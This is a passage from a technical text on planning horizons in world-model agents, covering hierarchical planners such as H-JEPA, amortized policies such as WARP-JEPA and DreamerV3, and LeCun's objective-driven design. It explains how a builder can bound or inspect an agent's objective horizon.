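Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′)],

so that Vₙ estimates the best total over exactly n further steps. A three-step search that ends in V₁₇ has an objective horizon of 20 steps, for roughly the computation of a three-step search. It would still miss whatever pays off after step 20, and none of these experiments measured how much of TD-MPC2's performance it would keep.

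## Planning over several timescales at once

A learned value function lets a short search account for events far beyond its last step. A builder can also make the search look further ahead by making each step longer. For example, a planner that only chooses which room to enter next can cover several minutes in a few steps, and a second planner can then work out the movements needed to reach that room.

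### Why builders stack planners

A planner whose world model advances five environment steps at a time needs 24 consecutive predictions to look 120 steps ahead, and each prediction adds error. With a model that advances forty steps at a time, it needs three. The search is also smaller, because the number of possible plans multiplies with each prediction.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* used recordings of robot arms to compare the predictions of an ordinary model and a long-step model. To predict two seconds ahead, the ordinary model needed up to 16 steps and the long-step model needed one. The ordinary model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the long-step model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. This is a reason to keep both models when an agent needs both precise movements and plans that reach further ahead.

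A model with longer steps can also leave out more detail. For example, a walking robot's position in the building ten seconds from now is much easier to predict than the position of its legs.

Intermediate goals help even when a task is short. V-JEPA 2-AC relied on people to supply them, but HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, generates its own. Given one image of the final scene, HWM picked and placed a cup in 70% of 50 trials on a real arm, and a box in 60%. A single-level planner with the same kind of low-level model never succeeded. When the team gave that planner a hand-made image of the grasp, it reached 80% with both objects, so its world model was good enough and the planner had lacked only an intermediate goal.

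### Earlier hierarchies and their rewards

Layered controllers, such as those in refineries, are older than learned world models. In 1992, Dayan and Hinton proposed *feudal reinforcement learning*, in which a manager sets tasks for a worker and rewards the worker for completing them. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh described *options*, which are policies with a rule for when to stop. A higher-level policy can select an option as if it were a single action. Director, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2022, combines a manager and a worker with a world model learned from images. The manager picks a goal in latent space, and the worker tries to reach it.

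Zhang and colleagues point out in their review that these methods learn subgoals and controllers by maximizing reward. A trained manager is therefore specific to the task that supplied the reward, and its long-run aim is stored in its weights, where a builder cannot easily read or replace it. HWM and its successor H-JEPA, from an overlapping team, train only on prediction and receive their goal when planning starts.

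### How H-JEPA works

The lowest level of H-JEPA is the reward-free model LeWM. Each level above it has an encoder for states, an encoder for actions, and a predictor. In the simulated tasks, level 2 works as follows:

zₜ⁽²⁾ = E⁽²⁾(z₂ₜ⁽¹⁾), mₜ = A⁽²⁾(a₂ₜ, a₂ₜ₊₁), ẑₜ₊₁⁽²⁾ = F⁽²⁾(zₜ⁽²⁾, mₜ).

The state encoder E⁽²⁾ turns every other level-1 latent state into a level-2 state. The action encoder A⁽²⁾ compresses the two level-1 actions between consecutive level-2 states into a *macro-action* mₜ, a list of four numbers. The predictor F⁽²⁾ then forecasts the next level-2 state. A level's *stride* is the number of environment steps that one of its steps covers. The stride is 5 at level 1 and doubles with each level, to 10, 20 and 40.

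Each level has LeWM's two losses, one for prediction and one against collapse, in its own latent space. Zhang and colleagues add up the losses and train all the levels together. Gradients from the upper levels pass down through the lower encoders, so level 1 also learns to encode images in a way that helps the longer predictions.

They used probes to see what each level retains. In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. In FourRoomDistractors, a dot has to pass through doors while a second dot wanders and sometimes jumps to a random place. The probes accurately recovered the position of the robot or the first dot at every level, but at higher levels they became worse at recovering the robot's joint angles and the wandering dot's position, which are hard to predict far ahead.

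This sorting did not happen in every environment. Zhang and colleagues compared how rapidly the fastest and slowest parts of each environment's state fluctuate. The ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7 where the higher levels dropped detail, and between 1.2 and 1.6 in the manipulation data, where they dropped little.

Planning runs from the top down. With two levels, the agent goes through these steps:

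1. It encodes the current image and the goal image at both levels.
2. The upper planner looks for H macro-actions that minimize ‖ẑ_H⁽²⁾ − g⁽²⁾‖², the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal.
3. The first state in that plan, ẑ₁⁽²⁾, becomes the subgoal.
4. The lower planner looks for two level-1 actions that minimize ‖E⁽²⁾(ẑ₂⁽¹⁾) − ẑ₁⁽²⁾‖². It makes this comparison in the upper latent space, so details that level 2 leaves out do not count.
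5. The agent carries out both actions, which take ten environment steps, and starts again from a new image.

With more levels, steps 3 and 4 repeat on the way down. Each planner improves many candidate plans by gradient descent. Physical actions have known limits but macro-actions do not, so the planner keeps each of a macro-action's four numbers within the middle 96% of the values seen in training. This makes it harder for the planner to exploit the model with macro-actions unlike those in the training data.

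### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues compared a flat planner, LeWM, with hierarchies of two to four levels. They chose the search settings on other tasks, with the same cap on computation for every depth. Each figure below is the percentage of 50 tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18 | 39 | 73 | 63 |
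| FourRoomDistractors | 41 | 81 | 96 | 80 |
| OGBench Cube | 32 | 47 | 60 | 55 |
| Push-T | 40 | 45 | 17 | 1 |

On AntMaze, the three-level planner reached 73% with less computation than the flat planner used for 18%. The size of this gain is uncertain, because *WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of faster planners for these models, retrained H-JEPA with the official settings and got 59% with three levels and 62% with four. The drop from three levels to four in the table may therefore be chance. Both retrained results are far above the flat model's 18%, although the study did not retrain the flat model.

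The gain on Cube from a third level needs a different explanation, because the task is so short that the three-level agent skips its top search. Training the third level may have improved the levels below it, or the gain may come from the search settings, which also changed.

### What the separate latent spaces add

HWM uses longer steps at higher levels but keeps one latent space for all of them. To compare it with H-JEPA, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM from their own code by replacing every encoder above level 1 with one that leaves its input unchanged. This version beat the flat planner on all four tasks. H-JEPA did about as well as HWM on FourRoom and Push-T, and moderately better on Cube. On AntMaze with three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM.

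A second experiment changed only the space in which the planner measures its cost. The planner searched with the level-1 model alone and had no subgoals. Before measuring the distance to the goal, it passed both the prediction and the goal through the upper encoders. With level 2, for example, the cost was

‖E⁽²⁾(ẑ⁽¹⁾) − E⁽²⁾(g⁽¹⁾)‖².

On AntMaze, the best of these costs gave success rates of 31% in the two-level model, 22% in the three-level model and 27% in the four-level model, compared with 18% for LeWM. On FourRoom, a level-3 cost raised the three-level model's success rate from 43% to 71%. The change did not help on the manipulation tasks, where the higher levels had dropped little detail. Measuring the cost at level 2 lowered the two-level model's success rate on Cube from 24% to 13% and made little difference on Push-T.

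Maps of the AntMaze costs suggest why the choice of latent space matters. At level 1, almost every place far from the goal is about equally distant from it in latent space, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. At higher levels, the distance grows smoothly along the corridors away from the goal.

In the three-level AntMaze model, however, a better cost function alone raises success to only 22%. Longer steps alone, as in HWM, raise it to a little more than half of the full 73%. Reaching 73% seems to require both, although the HWM figure comes from separately trained models.

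Subgoals help in part because they give the lower planner a cost that falls steadily. Zhang and colleagues measured how steadily the cost falls in recordings of expert behaviour, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when it falls at every step. Across the four tasks, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.75 for the level-1 distance to the final goal, and between 0.89 and 1.00 for the distance to the next subgoal. A planner that minimises the distance to the final goal may have to let that distance grow before it can reduce it further.

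### When subgoals mislead the levels below

On Push-T, adding a third level made the agent worse, and Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of training data. Each training clip for a three-level model must span at least 61 environment steps from a single episode. Push-T episodes average 125 steps, so the three-level model had 58% as many clips per pass through the data as LeWM, and the four-level model had 14% as many.

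In their tests of the separate levels, the three-level model's level-1 planner succeeded in 31% of trials when it aimed straight at the final goal, but in only 17% when it followed subgoals from above. Level 1 still worked fairly well, so the subgoals were probably the problem. Replacing the search procedure did not help, since none of the planners that Li and colleagues tried on their own three-level models exceeded 18%.

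The four-level model's top stride of 40 steps doesn't fully explain its failures. Li and colleagues blame that stride, which is too coarse to capture contact between the agent and the block, but planning with level 1 alone doesn't use it and also succeeded in only 1% of trials. Either joint training damaged level 1 or level 1 had too few clips to learn from.

A lower planner can't correct a bad subgoal, because its cost function contains only the distance to that subgoal. If the subgoal lies behind a wall, the planner will move as close to the wall as it can. With several levels, the error passes down, since each level derives its subgoal from the one above. Replanning from a new image every ten steps can remove a chance error, but a top-level model that is consistently wrong will keep producing the same kind of bad subgoal.

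*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* distinguishes plans that could not lead to the goal from plans that could, but whose first subgoal is too hard for the lower planner to reach. How many numbers make up the macro-action affects both problems. With fewer than four, the upper planner often failed to find a valid plan. With many more, it found valid plans, but their subgoals required detours that the lower planner could not find. On the real arm, hand-made subgoals raised HWM's success from 70% to 80% with the cup and from 60% to 80% with the box. These differences show roughly how much imperfect subgoals reduce success, although 50 trials are too few to be sure of the smaller one. HWM has no feedback from the lower planner when a subgoal is out of reach, and the paper suggests adding it in future work.

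The choice of recordings also matters at each level. Zhang and colleagues trained two-level AntMaze models one level at a time, so that each level could have its own data. The agent succeeded in 67% of trials when level 1 trained on random exploration and level 2 on purposeful walks, and swapping the datasets reduced this to 2%.

A subgoal can also be accurate but omit something important. In FourRoom, the upper levels drop the wandering dot because they can't predict it. This is harmless because the dot can't collide with the agent. A pedestrian near a delivery robot is just as hard to predict far ahead, but a subgoal that omits pedestrians won't make the lower planner avoid them, even if the planner's latent state shows where they are. The builder would have to add a cost or a constraint at level 1.

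### Recordings of real robots

Zhang and colleagues also trained a two-level H-JEPA on DROID, a collection of videos of people remotely operating robot arms, where the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. Prediction alone failed because an encoder can make prediction easy by encoding the background, which stays the same throughout an episode, and leaving out the arm. The anti-collapse loss does not prevent this, because latent states still differ between rooms.

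They added an *inverse-dynamics* loss, for which a further network I has to work out the action from two successive latent states:

‖I(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖².

An encoder that ignores the arm can't do well on this loss. Without the loss, the plans were no better than leaving the arm still.

No robot carried out any of the DROID plans. The team compared the planned path of the gripper with the path in the recording, using

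fidelity = 1 − d(plan, expert)/d(no movement, expert),

where d is the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far apart two paths are along their whole length. A score of 100% means the expert's path and 0% means staying still. On 16 clips of about seven seconds, which the team had picked for good lighting and visibility and kept out of training, H-JEPA scored higher than both HWM and the flat model. It also needed less planning computation than the flat model.

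On Cube, where a simulator can show whether the grasp succeeded, every attempt below a certain fidelity failed, and so did most attempts above it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat higher fidelity on DROID as evidence that one planner is better, but not of how much better. HWM has the stronger evidence on real robots because its team ran it on one.

### Adding up the horizons

All the FourRoom agents plan over nearly the same stretch of time, but they divide it differently.

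| Levels | Steps searched, top level first | Stride of the top level | Reach of the top search | Reach of the bottom search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 12, 2 | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 6, 2, 2 | 20 | 120 | 10 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 40 | 120 | 10 |

In the two-level agent, the upper planner searches up to 12 macro-actions of 10 environment steps each, or 120 steps in total. The lower planner searches two blocks of five steps. The four-level agent looks as far ahead as the two-level agent, but it searches at most three steps at any level, and a plan takes only nine predictions across all levels.

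The lower planner is myopic by any ordinary test, since its cost covers only ten environment steps. The agent as a whole has an objective horizon of at least 120 steps, because the upper planner chose the subgoal in that cost for its place in a 120-step plan. Like the overseer's approval in MONA, the subgoal passes a long-range forecast to a component with a short horizon. In H-JEPA, though, the forecast comes from the agent's own search, and no person needs to endorse it.

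A limit on the number of steps therefore does not limit how far ahead a hierarchical agent plans. If a builder allows 12 steps at the top and keeps adding levels that double the stride, the reach grows from 60 environment steps to 120, 240 and 480, even though H is unchanged. The reach grows much faster if each level makes the stride ten times longer. With seven such levels, a bottom level that advances one second at a time, and no planner searching more than two steps, the top search reaches 23 days ahead.

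The builder has to set the limit in time, at the top level:

H_top × stride_top ≤ T,

where T is the longest span that the objective may count. A limit of 30 environment steps would rule out the fourth level in FourRoom, because one of its steps already covers 40. The stride also has to have a known maximum. On the real arm, HWM learned from macro-actions of varying length, and two of them together could cover anything from a third of a second to four seconds. Counting macro-actions there gives only a range of times.

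This limit applies to the search, but the cost function can still reflect distance beyond it. On AntMaze, the upper-level distance grows with the length of corridor remaining, so it works partly as a terminal value. The agent also keeps the same goal each time it replans, so the goal image influences every plan. In FourRoom, it can replan up to 21 times within its 210-step budget, with the search getting shorter towards the end.

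To limit such an agent's horizon to T, the builder would have to give the top level only goals it can reach within T, and choose each new goal by a procedure that does not itself optimize for the longer run. If another planner chooses the goals, that planner is the real top level. For example, a refinery controller gets its goals from optimizers above it, so the whole system has the horizon of those optimizers.

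## Replacing the planner with a fast learned policy

A planner searches from scratch at every decision, even when it has solved almost the same problem before. In H-JEPA, the hierarchical planner from Zhang and colleagues, each level improves its candidate plans over at least 30 rounds of gradient descent, and the search restarts every ten environment steps. Li and colleagues found that search took 96.6% to 97.7% of each episode's time on long tasks, and that a four-level agent averaged 92 seconds per maze episode. Such a search is too slow for a drone that has to act ten times a second.

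*Amortization* moves the search into training. A network learns from many situations to produce, in a single pass at run time, what a planner would have found. This makes it harder to tell what the agent is optimizing, because the objective moves from a line of code into the network's weights.

### Three ways to train the policy

The builder can *imitate the planner*. They run the slow planner in many situations, record the action a\*(s) it chooses in each state s, and train the policy π to minimize

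‖π(s) − a\*(s)‖².

This loss compares single actions and includes no future steps, but the policy still inherits the planner's full objective horizon because the planner used that horizon to choose the actions. In the maintenance example, a policy trained to copy the three-day planner without a terminal value learns to run the machine until it breaks. If the same planner has a terminal value, the policy learns to service the machine, even though nothing in the policy's code refers to day 5.

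The builder can also train the policy to *minimize the predicted cost of its own rollouts*, which requires no planner. The policy acts inside the world model for H steps, and the gradient of the total cost passes back through the model into the policy's weights. The objective horizon is the rollout length plus whatever a terminal cost adds. With three-day rollouts and no terminal cost, the policy would let the machine break, no matter how long it trained.

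The remaining option is to *train the policy on long-run value*. A critic V estimates all later reward, and training makes actions more likely when they raise r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Even if every training rollout is short, the policy learns to optimize over the critic's horizon, which usually has no fixed end.

### WARP-JEPA

In WARP-JEPA, Li and colleagues combine predicted cost with a form of imitation. They replace the search at every level of H-JEPA and keep the world models frozen, so any change in success comes from how the agent plans.

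At the top level, a network receives the current latent state, the goal and the number of steps left, and proposes 32 plans. The frozen world model predicts where each plan would lead, and the agent follows the plan with the lowest predicted cost (*best-of-K selection*, with K = 32). Each lower level has its own network, which proposes 16 plans for reaching the subgoal set by the level above.

A network with only one output would learn the average of the recorded routes, which can fail at obstacles for the same reason as MPPI's averaging. The training loss therefore encourages the K proposals to differ:

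(1 − ε)·C_best + (ε/K)·Σₖ Cₖ + λ·minₖ ‖âₖ − a‖².

Here Cₖ is the predicted cost of plan k, C_best is the lowest of these costs, âₖ is the action sequence of plan k, and a is the recorded action sequence. With ε = 0.05, nearly all the training signal goes to the best plan, and the small remainder keeps the other outputs from going unused. The last term pulls the plan most similar to the recorded sequence closer to it, with λ = 0.05 at the top level and 1 below that level.

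The two cost terms cover the same span as the search they replace, up to 120 environment steps in FourRoom, but the imitation term has no such limit. Recorded actions reflect the demonstrators' aims, so a policy that imitates people who save battery for tomorrow may learn to save it too, even if the cost covers only the next ten seconds. A builder who needs a strict limit on the objective's horizon would have to know how far ahead the demonstrators were planning.

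The default version uses a small transformer at the top level. It picks one macro-action, gets the world model's prediction of the result, and then picks the next. On two-level models, picking macro-actions one at a time raised success by 8.8 points on Push-T and 8.0 on FourRoom compared with a network that outputs the whole plan at once. The same approach made no significant difference at the lower level, where plans are two steps long.

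| Task | Levels | Success: search | Success: WARP-JEPA | Seconds per episode: search | Seconds per episode: WARP-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 41% | 65% | 25.3 | 1.3 |
| FourRoom | 2 | 83% | 100% | 45.1 | 2.9 |
| AntMaze | 2 | 45% | 79% | 78.9 | 5.7 |
| AntMaze | 4 | 62% | 84% | 92.5 | 7.2 |
| Cube | 2 | 48% | 74% | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The success rates average three training runs, and the times come from ten episodes with the agent from one of those runs. Episodes ran 9.6 to 18.8 times faster across all the long tasks and hierarchy depths, and about three times faster on Cube, where episodes are short. The agent still searches towards the end of an episode, when it skips the upper levels and the lower levels go back to ten rounds of gradient descent. This search accounts for 9% to 33% of lower-level decisions on the long tasks.

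Training each default network took between 0.2 and 3.6 hours. On two-level Push-T the agent saves 24 seconds per episode, so the time saved would equal three hours of training after about 450 episodes. Each new world model requires training new networks.

### Lower predicted cost, fewer successes

Li and colleagues used Push-T to investigate why the faster agent also succeeds more often, testing the version that outputs whole plans at once. The search found plans with a lower median predicted cost (16.9) than the best of 32 learned proposals (73.7). But the agent that searched solved 42% of 150 tasks, while the agent with learned proposals solved 48%.

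That difference could easily be chance. But on 200 further tasks, the searching agent succeeded 37.5% of the time and the learned networks 53.5%, and with three newly trained world models the rates were 41% and 56% over 750 tasks. The advantage of the learned networks therefore looks real, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the top-level plans, because the searching agent also used search at the lower level. A cleaner test added five rounds of gradient descent to the learned proposals. This reduced the predicted cost from 73.7 to 23.2 but barely changed success over 350 tasks, which was 50.6% with gradient descent and 51.1% without it.

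The likely explanation is model exploitation. Li and colleagues also used the world model to score the actions in expert recordings, and the median cost was 215. In training, the goal is a later image from the same recording. If the test used goals of that kind, the recorded actions do reach the goal, and a perfect model would give them a cost near zero. A plan with a cost of 16.9 then fits the model's errors better than the actions that work. The imitation term should help by keeping proposals close to recorded behaviour, but the evidence is weak. Without it at the top level, success was 42.7% instead of 48%, which could again be due to chance on 150 tasks.

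Using the world model to select among proposals improves the success rate. The agent solved 18.7% of tasks with one proposal, 42% with eight and 48% with 32. Averaging the 32 proposals gave 28%, and choosing the best of 32 random plans gave 0%. The model's score is useful for choosing among plausible plans, but it becomes unreliable when a search minimizes it as far as possible.

### DreamerV3: learning in imagined rollouts

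Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe an agent that does no search at run time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the approach background planning and notes that DreamerV3's ancestor, PlaNet, still used MPC. DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic, and a policy called the *actor*. Training the actor and critic takes four steps:

1. The world model encodes a stored observation as a latent state.
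2. The actor chooses actions from there, and the world model predicts the resulting states and rewards over 16 steps, without touching the real environment.
3. The program works backwards from the last state to compute a return for each step, Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁], where vₜ is the critic's estimate and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the return relies on it. At the last step the return is simply the critic's estimate. (The full formula also stops counting when the episode ends.)
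4. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor's chosen action becomes more likely if the return was higher than the critic expected, and less likely if it was lower.

At run time the agent encodes its observation and samples an action from the actor's output. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. If every step gave the same reward, the 16 imagined steps would carry less than 5% of the total weight, and the critic's estimate would account for the rest. As with the three-step search in TD-MPC2, the rollout length is a poor indicator of the objective horizon.

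Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. In the best-known task, the agent has to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, without human demonstrations. At the game's 20 steps a second, the effective horizon is about 17 seconds, and a reward 50 seconds away has 5% of its full weight. At the start, the agent's objective therefore gives almost no weight to the diamond, but the agent can still finish the task because it also earns rewards for the items it collects on the way.

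The same kind of training has also worked on a real vehicle. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (Krinner, Aljalbout et al., 2025) trained policies for a racing quadrotor inside a world model, then flew them on the real quadrotor. As in rollout-cost training, the gradient of the return passed back through the world model to the actor. But each rollout ended with a critic's estimate of the remaining return, so the policy inherits the critic's horizon.

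### Copies of engineering controllers

Control engineers have trained networks to imitate model predictive control since the 1990s. If the system is linear and the objective is quadratic, they can instead compute the controller's action for every state in advance, as a set of simple formulas that each cover one region of states. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, whereas a network has a fixed size. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) lists a network that ran 4,000 to 5,000 times faster than the controller it imitated, on a simulated system with two state variables.

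That network had no guarantees. An MPC controller rejects any plan that breaks a limit, but a network trained to copy it only approximates its choices and so can break one. A small error can also take the system to a state unlike those in the training data, where the next error may be larger. Engineers have found three main ways to recover a guarantee.

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) starts with an MPC controller that tolerates errors in its actions up to a fixed size, then tests statistically whether a network trained to imitate it stays within that size. The test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a measured success rate is likely to be from the true one. An engineer needs about 23,000 independent trials to know with 99% confidence that the true rate is no more than one percentage point below the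 measured one, and some chance of failure always remains.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) aim for a deterministic guarantee in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. If every state is within d of a training example, and the controller's action and the network's output change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, then the network's error exceeds its error at the nearest example by at most (L₁ + L₂)d. The MPC design treats this error as a disturbance and keeps a safety margin from every limit. The margin grows with each step ahead, by the same formula as the compounding prediction errors described earlier, and over a long horizon it may leave no permitted plan.

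The number of training examples needed to cover the state space grows quickly with the number of state variables. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained a quadcopter controller with ten state variables on 9.6 million examples, equivalent to a grid with about five points per variable. Halving the grid spacing would take roughly a thousand times as many examples. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrate their method on a chemical reactor with four state variables.

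Hose and colleagues check the network's output while the system runs, so the network doesn't have to be uniformly accurate. The network outputs a plan of ten actions instead of a single action, and the program simulates the plan and tests it against every limit. The fallback is the patched plan from the stability proof for MPC with a terminal cost, which continues the last accepted plan. The program uses the fallback if the new plan breaks a limit or scores worse than the fallback on the MPC objective. If the simulation is exact, this guarantees that the vehicle stays within its limits and reaches its target even if the network is poor.

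In simulated flights near a wall, the network alone stayed within the limits 84.8% of the time. Adding the check kept it within them every time, and the program used the fallback for only 8% of decisions. The network and check together took 0.2 milliseconds, while solving the original optimization took more than a second. The solver started from scratch each time, which exaggerates the difference, but the checked network was still ten times faster than a single iteration of the solver.

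### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can learn to imitate a strong planner. They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had the engine Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

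Against human players on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the engine that had produced its training data. The gap was also about 410 points in a tournament among the programs. With a gap that size, the network would be expected to score roughly 9 points in 100 games against that engine. Search still adds a great deal in chess. In the same tournament, Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself, was rated 2418 when it used only its value network and 2858 when it searched 400 positions per move.

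The network learned to predict the chance of winning, so its objective extends to the end of the game, but it did not always finish games it was winning. When it was far ahead, several moves had an estimated 100% chance of winning, so mate in three scored no better than mate in five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, and could end up with a draw. A small discount per move would have favoured the faster win. The network's input also left out earlier positions, so it could not detect when it was about to repeat one for the third time, which allows a draw. It also made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

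Ruoss and colleagues worked around the first two problems for play on Lichess. When the top five moves all scored above 99%, they used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's move. The network therefore had some help from a planner in won positions when it earned its 2895 rating.

They also compared learning values with direct imitation, using a smaller network. The network solved 83% of a set of chess puzzles when trained on values for every move, and 66% when trained only to copy Stockfish's best move. Most of the difference came from the amount of data, because each position supplies one best move but about 30 move values.

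### What a builder can no longer inspect

With a planner, a builder can read the cost function, inspect the chosen and rejected plans, and see what the world model predicted for each. Amortizing the planner into a learned policy removes some or all of this information.

| System | Objective horizon | What remains visible at run time |
|---|---|---|
| WARP-JEPA | that of the search it replaces, apart from the imitation term | candidate plans, with predicted results and costs |
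| Quadcopter network | no fixed end, through the terminal cost | one plan, with its predicted path and cost |
| Chess network | end of the game | a chance of winning for each legal move |
| DreamerV3 | about 333 steps (effective) | probabilities of the next action, and the critic's estimate if the builder keeps the critic |

A builder can still run DreamerV3's actor inside its world model to forecast what the actor will do. But the forecast includes no rejected alternatives, so it doesn't show why the actor prefers its action. The chess network outputs a number for each move but no line of play. That output doesn't settle whether such networks look ahead internally.

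The builder also can no longer change the objective just by editing it. WARP-JEPA accepts a new goal image because its networks take the goal as an input. A new cost term, such as a penalty for coming close to pedestrians, would affect which of the 32 proposed plans it selects, but the builder would have to retrain the networks to change which plans it proposes.

For a bounded objective, the most serious loss is that the training examples may not determine the policy's horizon. The four-day maintenance planner applies the same explicit limit to every machine. Suppose a policy learns to imitate it from examples in which it services the machine on day 2. A planner that counts the machine's whole life could also choose day 2, so the examples fit both planners. Now suppose the policy gets a new machine that will break down at the end of day 8 unless it is serviced by day 2. The four-day planner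 would not service it, because the breakdown is outside its window, but the whole-life planner would. The training examples don't determine which of these the policy will do.

### When to keep the planner as a check

A run-time check is worth keeping wherever breaking a limit would have serious consequences, provided that the network outputs a whole plan and a safe fallback exists. Simulating the plan took only 0.15 milliseconds for the quadcopter, but in a system with a larger world model the check can use up much of the remaining time. In WARP-JEPA, the network that outputs whole plans takes 0.6 milliseconds to propose its 32 top-level plans, and the world model takes 30 milliseconds to score them. Without the scoring, though, the agent would fail in most of the cases where it now succeeds.

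The check should reject or select plans rather than optimize them further. On Push-T, extra optimization lowered the predicted cost but did not increase the number of successes. The check also has the same errors as the model it runs on. On four-level Push-T, the agent failed in at least 98% of trials whether it searched or used learned proposals, and using the same model to choose among the plans could not help.

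If there is no time to check the policy's choices during operation, the builder can compare them offline with the slow planner's choices on a sample of logged situations. If the two often disagree in one kind of situation, the policy needs more training data there. The sample should include situations unlike the training data, such as the machine that breaks on day 8, because agreement on familiar cases is only weak evidence about the policy's horizon. Running a policy without a planner is less risky when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as with an agent that plays video games.

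## A general-purpose design examined: LeCun's objective-driven AI

Each agent described so far learned one task or a family of similar ones. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes to combine the same kinds of parts into a general-purpose agent. The position paper, which he wrote while at Meta, contains no experiments. He says nearly all of its ideas come from earlier work and his contribution is a way to assemble them.

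### Six modules and a cost in two parts

*Perception* turns sensor readings into an estimate of the present state. The *world model* fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what may happen next. LeCun wants it to predict several possible futures when the outcome is uncertain. The *actor* proposes sequences of actions, and the *short-term memory* stores past and predicted states with their costs. The *configurator* adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. It would adapt a single world model to every task. Knowledge from one task could then help with another, but the agent could plan only one complex task at a time.

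The sixth module, the *cost*, gives each state a number that LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, a set of drives that the designer writes and that learning cannot change. A robot's intrinsic cost might rise when its body is under excessive force (like pain) or its battery is low (like hunger), and fall when it stands up, receives praise or encounters something new. TC is the trainable *critic*, which predicts future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

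LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting, but he lets the configurator change the weights on its drives. He suggests limiting the configurator to simple weights, because more complex adjustments could make the drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. He sets no minimum for the weights, though, so the configurator could switch a drive off by setting its weight to zero, without altering the drive itself.

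### Acting with and without a plan

The agent has two ways of acting, which LeCun compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast thinking. Mode-2, the slow one, is the MPC loop. The actor looks for the plan with the lowest total cost over the T predicted states:

F = Σₜ C(s[t]), for t from 1 to T.

Because every module is differentiable, the actor can use gradient descent. It can use tree search instead where small changes in an action cause sudden jumps in cost. After each action, the agent stores the state and its cost as training data for the critic.

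In Mode-1, the amortized version, the agent acts through a policy that has learned to imitate Mode-2's plans, without using the world model or the cost. An agent can run several such policies at once, so it is not limited to one task at a time when using practised skills.

### Guardrails along the whole path

The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails only briefly, but they are central to LeCun's 2024 slides. The slides divide the objective into a task cost, which measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and *guardrail costs*, immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The planner adds up the guardrail costs over every predicted state. In one of his examples, a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top level minimizes the distance to Paris and gives the level below the subgoal of reaching the airport. A plan in which a taxi got to the airport quickly by driving along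 the pavement would end in a good state, but the guardrail costs on the way would give it a high total cost. LeCun puts guardrails at every level of the hierarchy.

LeCun calls this scheme identical to MPC and advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in its favour. He recommends using reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. Even this limited use would let reward influence the world model, which builders avoid by training it without reward.

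### Whether the objective is short

The intrinsic cost depends on a single state, and LeCun describes it as measuring "instantaneous" discomfort. A planner that added up only this cost would have an objective horizon of T steps. But in the same passage he writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimize the intrinsic cost "over the long run", and just before that he gives the overall objective as staying in states that minimize the average energy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the paper, repeats the phrase about the long run. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, gives the aim as minimizing the expected future cost.

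The critic serves this aim. The first of the two roles LeCun gives it is to predict long-term outcomes without running the compute-intensive world model that far ahead. The critic is therefore a terminal value, and the agent he describes has a long-horizon objective.

How long depends on how the builder trains the critic, which LeCun leaves open. In his simplest version, the critic takes a stored state and learns to predict the intrinsic cost δ steps later by minimizing

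‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖².

With a fixed δ, costs after step T + δ would not count. LeCun also mentions training the critic to predict discounted future costs, in which case the objective has no fixed end.

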